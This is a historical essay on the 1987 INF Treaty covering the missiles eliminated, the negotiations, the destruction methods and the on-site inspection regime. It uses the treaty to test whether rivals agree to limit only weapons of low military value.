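# The 1987 INF Treaty and whether rivals give up weapons they value

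## Which missiles were at stake, and what claim is the treaty used to test?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or INF Treaty, was an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles. President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. Each country agreed to eliminate all its ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and never to have any again. Over the next three years they destroyed 2,692 missiles, with each other's inspectors watching. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012) note in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* that earlier nuclear agreements between the two powers had only limited how far their arsenals could grow.

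A common view in arms control research is that rivals limit only weapons they can easily do without. The INF Treaty looks like a counter-example, because both sides had recently built and deployed the missiles they gave up. Whether it is one depends partly on what those missiles were and why each side had them.

### Missiles, warheads and ranges

A warhead is the explosive charge, nuclear or conventional, and a missile is the vehicle that carries it to the target. Some missiles carry several warheads, so a force's missile and warhead counts can differ considerably. The INF negotiators used both counts in their arguments.

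Rocket engines drive a ballistic missile for the first part of its flight, and then it coasts along an arc. A cruise missile is more like a small pilotless aircraft. The treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987) defines it as a self-propelled vehicle that stays up by "aerodynamic lift over most of its flight path".

The treaty divides ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles into intermediate-range missiles, which fly more than 1,000 and at most 5,500 kilometres, and shorter-range missiles, which fly between 500 and 1,000. A missile in either band is an INF missile, whatever its warhead. The upper limit matches the range above which SALT II, a 1979 US–Soviet treaty on long-range weapons, counted a land-based missile as intercontinental.

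For decades the Soviet Union had aimed missiles of this class at its neighbours, chiefly in Western Europe. The older types, known in the West as the SS-4 and SS-5, each carried a single warhead and were not particularly accurate. They were slow to prepare because they burned liquid fuel, and hard to hide because they generally stayed in one place. Bohlen and colleagues write that NATO therefore hoped to spot the preparations through US reconnaissance and destroy the missiles before they were launched.

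The SS-20, which the Soviet Union began to field in the mid-1970s, took away most of that hope. It used solid fuel, so crews could fire it sooner, and a mobile launcher, so they could hide it until they raised it for launch. It carried three warheads and was more accurate than its predecessors. With a range of about 5,000 kilometres, it could hit most West European capitals from deep inside the Soviet Union and could also reach China, Japan and South Korea. That was just below the range at which SALT II limits began.

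### NATO's decision of December 1979

Officials under President Jimmy Carter were not much alarmed at first. They thought that US long-range missiles, together with the nuclear-capable aircraft and shorter-range weapons already in Europe, were enough to deter an attack. West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pressed the issue in a speech in late 1977, warning that the SS-20 was widening the Soviet lead in nuclear forces in Europe just as SALT II was about to write US–Soviet equality in long-range weapons into law. His warning reflected a European fear that a US president might not respond to a Soviet strike on Europe if the only way to do so was to launch missiles from the United States, which would invite retaliation against American cities.

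On 12 December 1979 the alliance's foreign and defence ministers, without France, agreed on a response in Brussels. Their communiqué, published by NATO (1979), described the danger as a "gap in the spectrum of NATO's available nuclear response to aggression". To close it, they planned to deploy two new types of American missile in Europe: 108 launchers for the Pershing II, a ballistic missile, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles (GLCMs). Each missile carried one warhead, for a total of 572, as many as about 190 SS-20s would carry.

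In the same communiqué the ministers backed an American offer to negotiate limits on this class of weapon. The limits had to be equal for both sides and adequately verifiable, and the talks would begin with land-based missiles. The ministers said they would re-examine how many missiles NATO needed in light of what the talks achieved. They also promised to withdraw 1,000 older US nuclear warheads from Europe and to fit the 572 new ones within the reduced total. The policy came to be called the dual-track decision. Its logic was that Moscow had little reason to bargain over missiles NATO did not have, so the commitment to deploy would give the negotiators something to trade.

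Neither American weapon was ready. The Pershing II had begun as an improved version of the Pershing IA, a missile already in West Germany with a range of about 800 kilometres. Its designers now had to extend that range to roughly 1,800 kilometres, enough to reach the western edge of Moscow from West Germany. Soviet negotiators insisted that the true figure was about 2,400, which would have put Moscow itself in range. The GLCM was a Tomahawk, a naval cruise missile, mounted on a mobile ground launcher that held four.

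The West German government refused to be the only host for the missiles because it wanted other allies to share the risk of Soviet retaliation. The plan therefore put Pershing IIs and cruise missiles in West Germany, and cruise missiles alone in Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium (Congressional Research Service, 1983). The first missiles were due in late 1983, which left almost four years for talks and protest.

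### The zero option

By late 1981, Reagan was president and large crowds in Western Europe were marching against the new missiles. In a speech on 18 November, he offered to cancel the Pershing II and GLCM deployments if the Soviet Union would dismantle its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s, a proposal soon called the zero option. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* (2013) reprints the speech at length. Formal negotiations opened in Geneva on 30 November.

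Reagan said the Soviet Union had 1,100 warheads on those three types of missile, including 750 deployed over the previous six years on mobile, accurate launchers. At three warheads per missile, those 750 would arm about 250 SS-20s. The United States had no comparable missiles, and Reagan put the overall Soviet advantage in intermediate-range nuclear forces at about six to one. Time's *A New Numbers Game* objected that this left out American aircraft and submarines within reach of the Soviet Union, as well as the weapons of the NATO allies. The independent International Institute for Strategic Studies in London put the ratio nearer three to one. Moscow used a different count and found rough parity. Much of the disagreement was about which other weapons could do the same job as the missiles under negotiation, which also affects any estimate of how much those missiles were worth.

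Fischer's *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative* explains that many observers thought the offer unfair and insincere because the Soviet Union would scrap an arsenal it had already deployed, while the United States would give up a deployment that was still two years away and that protests might prevent. The Kremlin immediately rejected the offer as a "propaganda ploy". The Press' *Soviets pour scorn on Reagan call* (1981), a newspaper report from that week, reported the Soviet complaint that the speech aimed to put as much pressure as possible on public opinion, especially the West European peace movement. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was about to visit West Germany.

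Some of the suspicion came from inside the US government, according to testimony collected in Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who championed the zero option, had little wish for an agreement and did not mind that the proposal seemed impossible to negotiate. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, objected to it for that reason. Perle recalled that Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, hesitated at first because he feared the Soviets would accept. Thomas Graham, an arms control official who later served on the US delegation, called the proposal "a formula for stalemate", and Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official, said that some of its designers believed they had found an offer Moscow would refuse.

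The proposal was also meant to answer the protesters, and its origins suited that purpose. The encyclopedia entry *Zero-Option* traces the idea to West Germany's Social Democratic party in 1979. On the evening of the speech, Richard Burt of the State Department joked to a peace activist that the administration had taken it from the movement's banners. According to Time, Perle made it stricter by requiring the Soviets to give up their SS-20s in Asia too, because a mobile missile could always be moved back within range of Europe.

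Reagan probably meant the offer, though several of the people who drafted it expected it to fail. In *National Security Decision Directive Number 15* (1981), the order that set the US position two days before the speech, the White House promised to "negotiate in good faith". This is weak evidence by itself, because official papers tend to contain such phrases. But Fischer shows that Reagan detested nuclear weapons, called for their abolition about 150 times as president, and saw the zero option as a first step towards it. Most of his advisers did not share that aim. Reagan's diary for the day of the speech (Reagan 1981, *Diary Entry*) records a request for "total elimination" and some amusement that the Soviet news agency was furious, with no hint of a trick.

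Many others shared their expectation. Bohlen and colleagues write that most analysts thought the zero option a "non-starter". An American diplomat interviewed for ADST's oral history *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016) remembered that it had seemed "impossible and ridiculous". Six years later Moscow accepted a wider version that also covered shorter-range missiles.

### The claim about weapons of little value

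Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* gives a clear modern statement of the view the INF Treaty seems to contradict. They argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, meaning its cruelty, its indiscriminate effects or its tendency to destabilise. Their main example is that states have widely renounced chemical weapons but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible. They attribute this to the greater military value of nuclear weapons, and conclude that arms control "is most often successful for weapons that are not especially valuable".

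The low-value thesis is a stricter version of this claim, confined to the Cold War. It holds that the rivals agreed to limit *only* weapons of little military value to them. The word "only" makes the thesis easy to test, because one clear exception would refute it, while a claim about what happens "most often" would be only slightly weakened. The relevant measure is marginal military value, meaning what a weapon adds beyond the other forces that could do its job. Even a formidable missile may add little to an arsenal whose other weapons can hit the same targets.

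Five agreements usually stand as the evidence:

- The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 forbids, in the summary by Dorn (2012), in *Multilateral Arms Control and Disarmament Treaties*, any measures of a military nature on the continent.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 keeps nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction out of orbit and off the Moon.
- The Seabed Treaty of 1971 keeps the same weapons off the ocean floor.
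- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons that *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, describes as unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional arms.
- The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 prohibits the hostile use of techniques that alter the environment.

Lamberth and Scharre class all five as pre-emptive, and suggest that a weapon is easier to ban when armed forces do not yet rely on it. President Richard Nixon made a similar point in 1969. In a message quoted in Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*, he said that the proposed seabed agreement, like the treaties on Antarctica and outer space, would prevent an arms race before it began.

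In the seabed talks, too, a useful capability stayed outside the ban. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the first Soviet draft would have outlawed every military use of the ocean floor, including fixed systems for tracking submarines. The American draft covered only weapons of mass destruction, and the final treaty followed that narrower approach. This fits the thesis well, though the United States also objected that nobody could verify a complete ban.

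*The Tragedy of Productivity* applies this thesis to AI. It rates AI's strategic value as extreme, both in the economy and in war, and so expects restraint to be harder than it was with biological or chemical weapons. If the INF Treaty is a real exception to the thesis, that inference is somewhat weaker.

### Two readings of the treaty

On one reading, the treaty refutes the low-value thesis. The SS-20 was the most modern Soviet missile of its class, and the Soviet Union kept deploying it throughout the first two years of talks. NATO considered its own new missiles important enough to deploy despite mass protests. Both arsenals were already in place by 1987, so the agreement to eliminate them was not pre-emptive. A defender of the thesis has to reply that the missiles added little to the superpowers' other weapons. Bohlen and colleagues provide some support for that reply when they write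 of "strategic insurance", meaning that each side could give up its INF missiles more freely because it kept its long-range ones.

On the rival reading, the missiles may have been valuable, but deep cooperation needs a thaw, a broad improvement in relations that goes well beyond the agreement, and the INF Treaty came about because the Cold War was ending. The strategist Colin Gray made the general argument in *House of Cards* (1992). According to the jacket text reproduced by LibraryCat, the fortunes of arms limitation have "merely reflected the temperature of international relations". Bauer, in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, describes the resulting paradox that states can get arms control only when they don't need it. A more neutral source, the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, also finds that progress in nuclear talks depended on the state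 of US–Soviet relations and sped up as the Cold War was ending.

The argument is still made today. Trachtenberg (2025) contends that Russia and China want to displace the United States as the leading power, and that such opposed aims make meaningful arms control impossible. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, derides the idea that hostile opponents would limit capabilities "they deem critical to their political goals". This combines a claim about how much rivals value their weapons with a claim about how hostile they are, and the INF Treaty can help to test the two claims separately.

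The treaty might show both that rivals sometimes give up weapons they value and that they do so only when they are ceasing to be rivals. Testing the low-value thesis means asking what the missiles could do that other weapons could not. Testing the role of the thaw depends most on the order of events. The United States made its offer in 1981, when US–Soviet relations were bad. Between the Soviet refusal and the Soviet acceptance, NATO deployed its missiles and Gorbachev came to power, and either change might explain the reversal. The treaty may also have led to the thaw, rather than the reverse. Bohlen and colleagues think it made possible the larger changes that followed.

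## What did the treaty ban, and what was destroyed?

How much each side gave up depends on the exact terms, because a ban on one kind of missile can leave close substitutes untouched. The treaty text, which the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* (1987) reproduces with all the annexes, did more than abolish the missiles and forbid the two countries to own any again. Article VI forbade them to produce or flight-test such missiles, or to make launchers or stages for them. (A stage is one of the rocket sections that burn in turn.)

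The ban applied worldwide. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the two sides had agreed on a plan to remove these missiles from Europe but let each country keep enough elsewhere to carry 100 warheads. The final treaty allowed no such exception, so the Soviet Union also had to eliminate its missiles in Asia. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, puts about a third of the Soviet INF force east of the Urals, including 162 SS-20s facing China.

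The treaty had no end date. Either country could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The withdrawing country had to state what those events were, but nobody else had to agree that they were serious enough.

### What counted as a banned missile

The treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance over which its owner had tested it, and a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. Once a side had tested or deployed a type of missile as a weapon, every missile of that type counted under the treaty.

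These range rules applied only to missiles that the treaty did not list by name. The treaty banned the listed types whatever their test record, including the SS-23, a Soviet ballistic missile in the shorter-range band. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *INF Treaty* records the Soviet view that the SS-23 had never flown 500 kilometres in a test and was listed at American insistence. If so, the Soviet Union scrapped a whole type of missile that the general definition would have let it keep.

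After US senators raised concerns, the two governments exchanged notes on 12 May 1988 confirming that the ban covered missiles carrying "any warhead, mechanism or device" meant to damage a target, including kinds not yet invented.

### Declared stockpiles and deadlines

Along with the treaty, the two sides signed a memorandum giving the number and location of every missile and launcher each had on 1 November 1987, the map coordinates of the bases, and the length and weight of each type. Both governments had to update the data within 30 days after the treaty took effect and every six months after that. They also corrected mistakes, down to the coordinates of a launcher factory in Volgograd.

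The first lists showed 859 American missiles and 1,836 Soviet ones, close to the final totals of 846 and 1,846. They also show that NATO had only partly carried out its 1979 plan. All the Pershing IIs, 120 including spares, were in West Germany, but only 309 of the 464 planned GLCMs had reached bases in Europe, and the Dutch base had none. Of the deployed Soviet shorter-range missiles, 107 were in East Germany and 39 in Czechoslovakia.

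From then on, an INF missile could be only at a declared site or in transit between two declared sites, and transit could last at most 25 days. A missile found anywhere else would have violated the treaty, even if the overall count was right.

The treaty required both sides to eliminate their shorter-range missiles within 18 months, by 30 November 1989, and their intermediate-range missiles within three years, by 1 June 1991. Because the two sides started from very different numbers, they set an interim limit at 29 months in warheads instead of matching each other missile for missile. By then, each side's deployed intermediate-range launchers could carry no more than 171 warheads, which for the Soviet Union meant 57 SS-20s.

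### What each side destroyed

The table is based on the On-Site Inspection Agency's history of the eliminations (2019). The United States created the agency in January 1988 to run its inspections.

| Missile | Owner | Range band | Number eliminated | Last one destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pershing II | United States | Intermediate | 234 | 6 May 1991 |
| GLCM | United States | Intermediate | 443 | 1 May 1991 |
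| Pershing IA | United States | Shorter | 169 | 6 July 1989 |
| **US total** | | | **846** | |
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | Intermediate | 654 | 12 May 1991 |
| SS-4 | Soviet Union | Intermediate | 149 | 22 May 1990 |
| SS-5 | Soviet Union | Intermediate | 6 | 16 August 1989 |
| SSC-X-4 (cruise missile) | Soviet Union | Intermediate | 80 | In the first treaty year |
| SS-23 | Soviet Union | Shorter | 239 | 27 October 1989 |
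| SS-12 | Soviet Union | Shorter | 718 | 25 July 1989 |
| **Soviet total** | | | **1,846** | |

The Soviet Union destroyed exactly 1,000 more missiles than the United States. The gap in warheads was wider. The memorandum lists three warheads for each SS-20 and one for every other type of missile, so the Soviet missiles could carry 3,154 warheads and the American ones 846, a ratio of nearly four to one.

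Not all of the missiles destroyed were front-line equipment. The 169 American Pershing IAs were in storage, and only one launcher for them still existed. The SSC-X-4 had never entered service, and the SS-4s and SS-5s were older Soviet types. The treaty also banned the American Pershing IB, of which there were none. But the three types at the centre of the dispute, the SS-20, the Pershing II and the GLCM, were modern weapons in service, and they made up about half of the missiles destroyed (1,331 of 2,692).

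Besides the missiles, the treaty required the two sides to eliminate launchers, transport vehicles, launch canisters, shelters and training missiles. In *The INF Treaty*, Roland Lajoie, an American general and the inspection agency's first director, put the Soviet total at some 6,000 items.

### Methods of destruction

A protocol to the treaty set out how to destroy each type so that nobody could reassemble it. Many of its instructions call for cuts "at locations that are not assembly joints", because a missile that has only been unbolted can be bolted together again.

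The work took place at 12 sites. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Elimination Inspections*, eight were in the Soviet Union, three in the United States and one in West Germany. The methods varied with the missile:

- American crews bolted the Pershing rocket motors to a stand and fired them until the fuel had burned away, a method known as static firing. They then crushed the empty casings and buried what was left on army land.
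- They drained the fuel from the GLCMs and sawed the missiles in half lengthwise. The protocol also required them to cut off the wings and tail. Lajoie describes the Air Force doing this around the clock for 48 hours, usually over a weekend, and then preparing the next batch.
- Soviet crews blew up most of their SS-20s and the shorter-range missiles.
- The liquid-fuelled SS-4 and SS-5 had no solid fuel to burn off, so crews cut off the engine nozzles and cut the fuel tanks in two.

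Crews also cut up the launchers. They removed the lifting mechanism from each Pershing II launcher, then cut the vehicle's chassis in half. The rules for the SS-20 launcher required crews to remove only the last 78 centimetres or so of the chassis behind the rear axle, which left most of the vehicle intact.

Each side could also destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them within the first six months. The Soviet Union fired 72 SS-20s from two bases in Siberia, Chita and Kansk. A Soviet officer told Lajoie that this was the "natural" death of a missile. The United States launched none because of the cost and complexity. To keep the launches from serving as tests, the negotiators barred both sides from collecting flight data, except what they needed for range safety, and from using the missiles as targets for interceptors. All 72 missiles launched on time and no standby missiles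 were needed, so the SS-20s that the Soviet Union gave up seem to have been in good working order.

Finally, each country could keep up to 15 missiles for display, after removing the fuel and disabling the launching gear.

### One missile, from base to signed report

The treaty required the Soviet Union to withdraw its SS-20 missiles in complete units, so an SS-20 bound for Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia, left its base with its whole regiment. Moscow had to announce the destruction at least 30 days ahead and state the number and type of missiles. Technicians could remove the nuclear device and guidance parts before the missile arrived.

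At the range, the American inspectors compared what they found with what Moscow had announced. The SS-20 lay in its launch canister with both ends open so they could measure it and confirm the type. Lajoie recalled that during one such check, several inspectors sheltered from a sudden rainstorm inside the canister. Four years earlier, when he was an army attaché in Moscow, he would have been in serious trouble for going anywhere near the range.

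The Soviet crew crushed the front section, which had held the warheads. After everyone withdrew to a safe distance, the crew blew up the missile. The inspectors then returned to check that nothing usable remained. Their leader had two hours to hand over a factual report in English and Russian. He and one of the Soviet escorts signed it, and each side kept a copy. Moscow then had 48 hours to send formal notice, and the missile officially counted as eliminated only after it did.

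The Soviet Union destroyed its first SS-20 in this way on 22 July 1988. Lajoie places the first elimination in August, but the agency's history cites a Soviet news report from 22 July. The United States carried out its first elimination on 8 September at an army ammunition plant in Marshall, Texas. Vice President George Bush, about a hundred journalists and twelve Soviet inspectors watched two Pershing IA stages burn.

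Both countries finished destroying their shorter-range missiles before the November 1989 deadline. The United States destroyed its last GLCM on 1 May 1991 and its last Pershing II five days later. The Soviet Union blew up its last two SS-20s at Kapustin Yar on 12 May, or on 11 May according to the U.S. Department of State. Soviet crews cut up the last SS-20 launchers on 28 May, a few days before the deadline for intermediate-range systems.

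### What the treaty left alone

For all this detail, the treaty covered a narrow slice of the two arsenals. It did not touch the following:

- Nuclear devices and guidance parts could stay in their owner's hands. Richter notes that the treaty had no provisions for counting, checking or dismantling warheads. Crews destroyed the shell around the nuclear device, and the device itself went home.
- Missiles launched from ships, submarines and aircraft remained legal at any range. A country could even test them from land, as long as it used a fixed test launcher that looked different from the banned kind.
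- Ground-launched missiles outside the two range bands stayed legal.
- British and French nuclear forces did not count. Moscow had wanted to include them in the Western total, and Washington had insisted on a strictly two-sided deal.
- Missiles built only to shoot down aircraft or other missiles were exempt, as were rockets for research, within limits.
- Former INF bases could serve other forces. Lajoie's example is an SS-20 base that becomes a base for the SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union could also go on building the SS-25, although its second stage was almost the same size as the SS-20's.

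The first two exemptions matter most for judging what the rivals gave up, because a country could in principle put the same nuclear device on a missile at sea. Judging whether such weapons could replace the banned ones requires assessing their military value.

### West Germany's Pershing IAs

West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles nearly held up the agreement. The United States kept the nuclear warheads for them. Richter notes that the missiles could reach the area of the Polish–Soviet border. In the 1987 talks, Moscow demanded that the treaty cover the warheads. The Americans refused because they were negotiating only about US and Soviet missiles.

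Chancellor Helmut Kohl at first meant to keep West Germany's 72 missiles. The Christian Science Monitor's *Kohl announces Euromissile position* (1987) reported in June that he accepted a ban on the superpowers' shorter-range missiles on the understanding that West Germany's would stay. His defence ministry still held that position in late July, when its spokesman said Bonn needed the missiles as long as it faced superior Soviet conventional forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

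On 26 August Kohl gave way and announced that West Germany would dismantle the missiles and not replace them with newer ones if the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped all of theirs. This was a unilateral promise, outside the treaty. The White House welcomed it the same day. *Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater* (1987) repeated that the German missiles had never been a subject for US–Soviet talks and that their future was for West Germany to decide, in consultation with NATO.

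Kohl was giving up little of military value. Gassert's *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* describes ageing weapons from the 1960s that were fast losing their usefulness but still had political and symbolic value. This part of the bargain fits well with the thesis that rivals give up weapons they value little.

Time reported that Moscow praised the pledge but still wanted a specific American commitment on the warheads. It appears to have got something close to one. The treaty never mentions the German missiles, but a clause in the elimination protocol covers re-entry vehicles (the shells that protect warheads on their way down) released "by unilateral decision" from "existing programs of cooperation". The owner had to bring these home and destroy them in the last fifteen days of the three-year period, after all the US and Soviet missiles had been eliminated.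 The description fits the American re-entry vehicles for the Pershing IAs, and the clause let Washington and Moscow settle the matter without making West Germany a party to the treaty.

The treaty's inspections did not cover West Germany's missiles or the shorter-range missiles held by East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria. According to Richter, all these missiles were destroyed between 1991 and 2002, in each case by decision of the government that held them.

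## How did each side check the other?

Each side had two ways to check the other's compliance. The older was watching from outside with satellites and other sensors, which arms control treaties call national technical means. The treaty also used a newer method, on-site inspection, in which teams from each country visited the other's bases, depots and factories and counted and measured what they found.

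The United States had proposed on-site inspection to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years, according to *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, the opening chapter of an official US history. Few agreements before the late 1980s had included it. The closest precedent was the Stockholm Document of September 1986, under which 35 states let small teams of officers observe large military exercises. They carried out five inspections in 1987, the document's first full year. The INF Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union more than 340 inspections in its first year.

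The United States put its On-Site Inspection Agency in the Department of Defense. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, a ten-person military task force had compared the Pentagon with the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had 188 staff, and concluded that only the Pentagon could get teams ready in time. The inspection agency started in February 1988 with about 40 people in a vacant office. That spring it rehearsed inspections at all 31 American missile sites, with Americans playing the Soviet inspectors and speaking Russian. Its Soviet counterpart was the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Moscow, under General Vladimir Medvedev, which also handled the treaty's official messages.

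### From landing to signed report

Most inspections followed the same timetable. At least 16 hours before landing, the inspecting side sent the inspectors' names and arrival time, but not the site they would inspect. The team flew to a fixed point of entry, such as Moscow or Washington, and waited there for at least four hours before its leader named the site. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there. This gave them at least 20 hours' notice of an inspection, but no more than nine hours' notice of its location.

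An inspection team normally had ten members, at least two of whom spoke the hosts' language. After a briefing from the site commander, the inspectors had 24 hours to search the area marked on the treaty's site diagram. They could look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold a banned item. Escorts stayed with them throughout.

The inspectors had measuring tapes, portable scales, torches, a compass and two Polaroid cameras, but could not take photographs themselves. If something did not match the treaty documents and the escorts could not explain it, the team leader could ask for a picture. An escort then took two, one for each side. As at the elimination sites, the visit ended with a signed factual report. Officials in the two capitals decided whether the facts amounted to a violation, and could take disputes to the Special Verification Commission, a joint US–Soviet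 body that met in Geneva.

The first American team landed in Moscow on 1 July 1988, and its leader, Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley, named the SS-20 base at Rechitsa in Byelorussia as the site to inspect. The Soviets got the team there within the nine-hour deadline, and the inspectors searched the whole site in about eight hours.

### The five kinds of inspection

In the first 60 days of inspections, from 1 July to 29 August 1988, each side carried out *baseline* inspections to check the other's declared stockpile. American teams covered 129 of the 130 listed Soviet sites, all but the missile plant at Votkinsk, where American inspectors were moving in to watch the gates. Soviet teams covered all 31 listed American sites. Together the two sides counted 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items.

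Each side also needed reference measurements so that later teams could tell a banned missile from a permitted one. An American team under Commander John Williams went to six Soviet elimination sites, picked one missile of each type at random, and measured and weighed it. Lajoie recalled that the Soviets at first refused to take the SS-20 out of its canister, saying it became too unstable outside. They eventually removed it and separated its two stages, which the Americans measured and weighed with their own instruments.

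In *elimination* inspections, each side watched the other destroy its missiles and launchers. The side destroying them gave 30 days' notice, and the inspectors then gave 72 hours' notice of their arrival. They stayed until the work was finished, which could take weeks.

After one side had removed the missiles from a base and dismantled the structures that supported them, it declared the base closed. The other side then had 60 days to confirm this through a *closeout* inspection. Getting to the sites could be harder than inspecting them. In the autumn of 1988, one American team travelled 37,000 kilometres in five weeks to watch missiles being destroyed at Saryozek in Kazakhstan and Kansk in Siberia, and then to check a closed SS-12 base near the Pacific.

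Short-notice inspections let each side go back to any listed site, open or closed, to see whether missiles had returned. Former production plants were exempt. Each country could make 20 such visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, for a total of 185.

Under *portal monitoring*, each side could station up to 30 inspectors continuously at one of the other's factories for up to 13 years to check what came out of the gates. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter but not go inside.

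The table gives the rules and the totals for the first six years. The totals come from the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

| Inspection | How often | Time on site | By the US, to June 1994 | By the Soviet Union or Russia, to June 1994 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Once per site, July–August 1988 | 24 hours | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | At every destruction | Until the work ended | 137 | 109 |
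| Closeout | Once per site | 24 hours | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | 20, then 15, then 10 a year | 24 hours | 105 | 105 |
| **Total visits** | | | **459** | **275** |
| Portal monitoring | Continuous, at one plant each | Up to 13 years | Votkinsk | Magna |

### Reconciling the counts

Other sources give different totals, mostly because they stop counting at different dates. In May 1991 the agency's second director, General Robert Parker, cited more than 400 American inspections and more than 230 Soviet ones. Over the next three years each side used its full quota of 45 short-notice visits. Subtracting those visits from the 1994 totals leaves 414 American and 230 Soviet inspections, close to Parker's figures.

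A few small differences remain between the counts. The text of the agency's 1994 report gives 452 American and 270 Soviet visits, slightly fewer than the totals from its own table. Harahan counts 114 American and 31 Soviet baseline inspections, three fewer on each side than the table, and neither source explains why. His yearly closeout figures add up to 133 American and 31 Soviet, while the agency counts only 100 American closeouts. He includes baseline visits that doubled as closeouts, and he may also be counting sites rather than trips. Lajoie gives 133 as the number of Soviet "inspectable activities", at 117 separate locations, so one trip could close out more than one activity.

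American teams made more visits because there were four times as many Soviet sites, but both sides used their short-notice inspection rights equally and in full. Inspections continued after the Soviet Union broke up, and the parties added points of entry in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

### The gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The treaty's hardest technical problem was at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals. The plant there had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages, travelled in canisters of similar size and weight, and left the plant in similar railway wagons. The SS-25 had three stages, one more than the SS-20. According to Harahan, its second stage was 3.07 metres long, compared with 2.87 metres on the SS-20.

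The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes the American worry that the Soviets would sneak an SS-20 out in a canister for the slightly larger SS-25. An inspector who saw only the outside of the canister could not have known which missile it held.

In return for American access to Votkinsk, Soviet inspectors got a post at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Their job was simpler than the Americans' because production of those motors had stopped in June 1987. Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed through the site in a week. The Soviet inspectors measured any load longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the dimensions of a Pershing II's first stage. The treaty also allowed them to install an X-ray scanner, but they chose not to.

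The Americans used several layers of checks at Votkinsk. Ground sensors raised an alarm whenever a vehicle left, and an infrared device compared its outline with the dimensions of an SS-20. If a railway wagon was carrying a missile, the inspectors stopped and measured the wagon, then went inside to measure the canister. Eight times a year they could choose a wagon, have it moved into a heated building and have the end of the canister removed to look in. But it was hard to see past the missile's third stage to the second, which they most needed to measure.

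The X-ray scanner, CargoScan, was meant to solve this. A cable pulled the wagon between an X-ray source and a detector, and the beam passed through the wagon, the canister and part of the missile. Inspectors could work out the length and diameter of the second stage from the image. Lajoie admitted that an SS-20 in a sleeve "may not be the most likely cheating scenario" at the one place in the Soviet Union where 30 Americans were permanently on watch. But Washington did not regard its monitoring at Votkinsk as complete until the scanner was working, which took 20 months.

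### The scanner dispute of March 1990

American experts declared the scanner ready in January 1990, after Soviet crews had put up the building for it. In late February Soviet officials raised objections about storing images on magnetic tape, the procedures for operating the scanner jointly, and X-ray safety. The American commander on site, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and a follow-up agreement of December 1989 already allowed its use, but the Soviets disagreed.

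On 1 March a wagon carrying a missile left the plant. The Americans measured it by hand and asked to scan it. The Soviets refused, and the two sides agreed to keep the wagon in a building on the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments talked. On the evening of 9 March, Soviet officials said they were taking it away.

Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked them to open the canister, which they did. Two more missile wagons left the same day after a manual inspection but without a scan.

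Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The two governments then sent delegations to Votkinsk, where they spent five days going through the procedures and agreed on technical changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the scanner. The scanner was in use by the end of March.

This was a serious breach of procedure, but probably not an attempt to smuggle out an SS-20. A government hiding a banned missile would have had little reason to hold the wagon under American observation for over a week and then open the canister. The complaint about tape storage suggests that the Soviets were worried about secrecy. Each image was a lasting record of the inside of one of their most modern missiles, which the treaty did not cover.

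### Neutrons at the bases

The Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases to the SS-25, and American negotiators worried that a canister on an SS-25 launcher in the field might hold a banned SS-20. Senator Jesse Helms raised the point at the Senate hearings. Opening every canister would have been slow and would have exposed the SS-25, which the treaty allowed.

The negotiators used neutron readings to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s inside their canisters. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, some of which escape through the canister wall. The SS-25 carried one warhead and the SS-20 carried three, so their neutron patterns differed. In the summer of 1989, Commander Williams took a special team to one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base to record reference readings, which their Soviet escorts confirmed.

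At a converted base, inspectors could set up a detector outside each canister. If the reading was within 50 per cent of the reference reading, they accepted that the missile was not a banned one. Otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also pick one canister at random and look inside. The margin could be this wide because the inspectors only needed to tell one warhead from three, not learn anything about the warheads' design.

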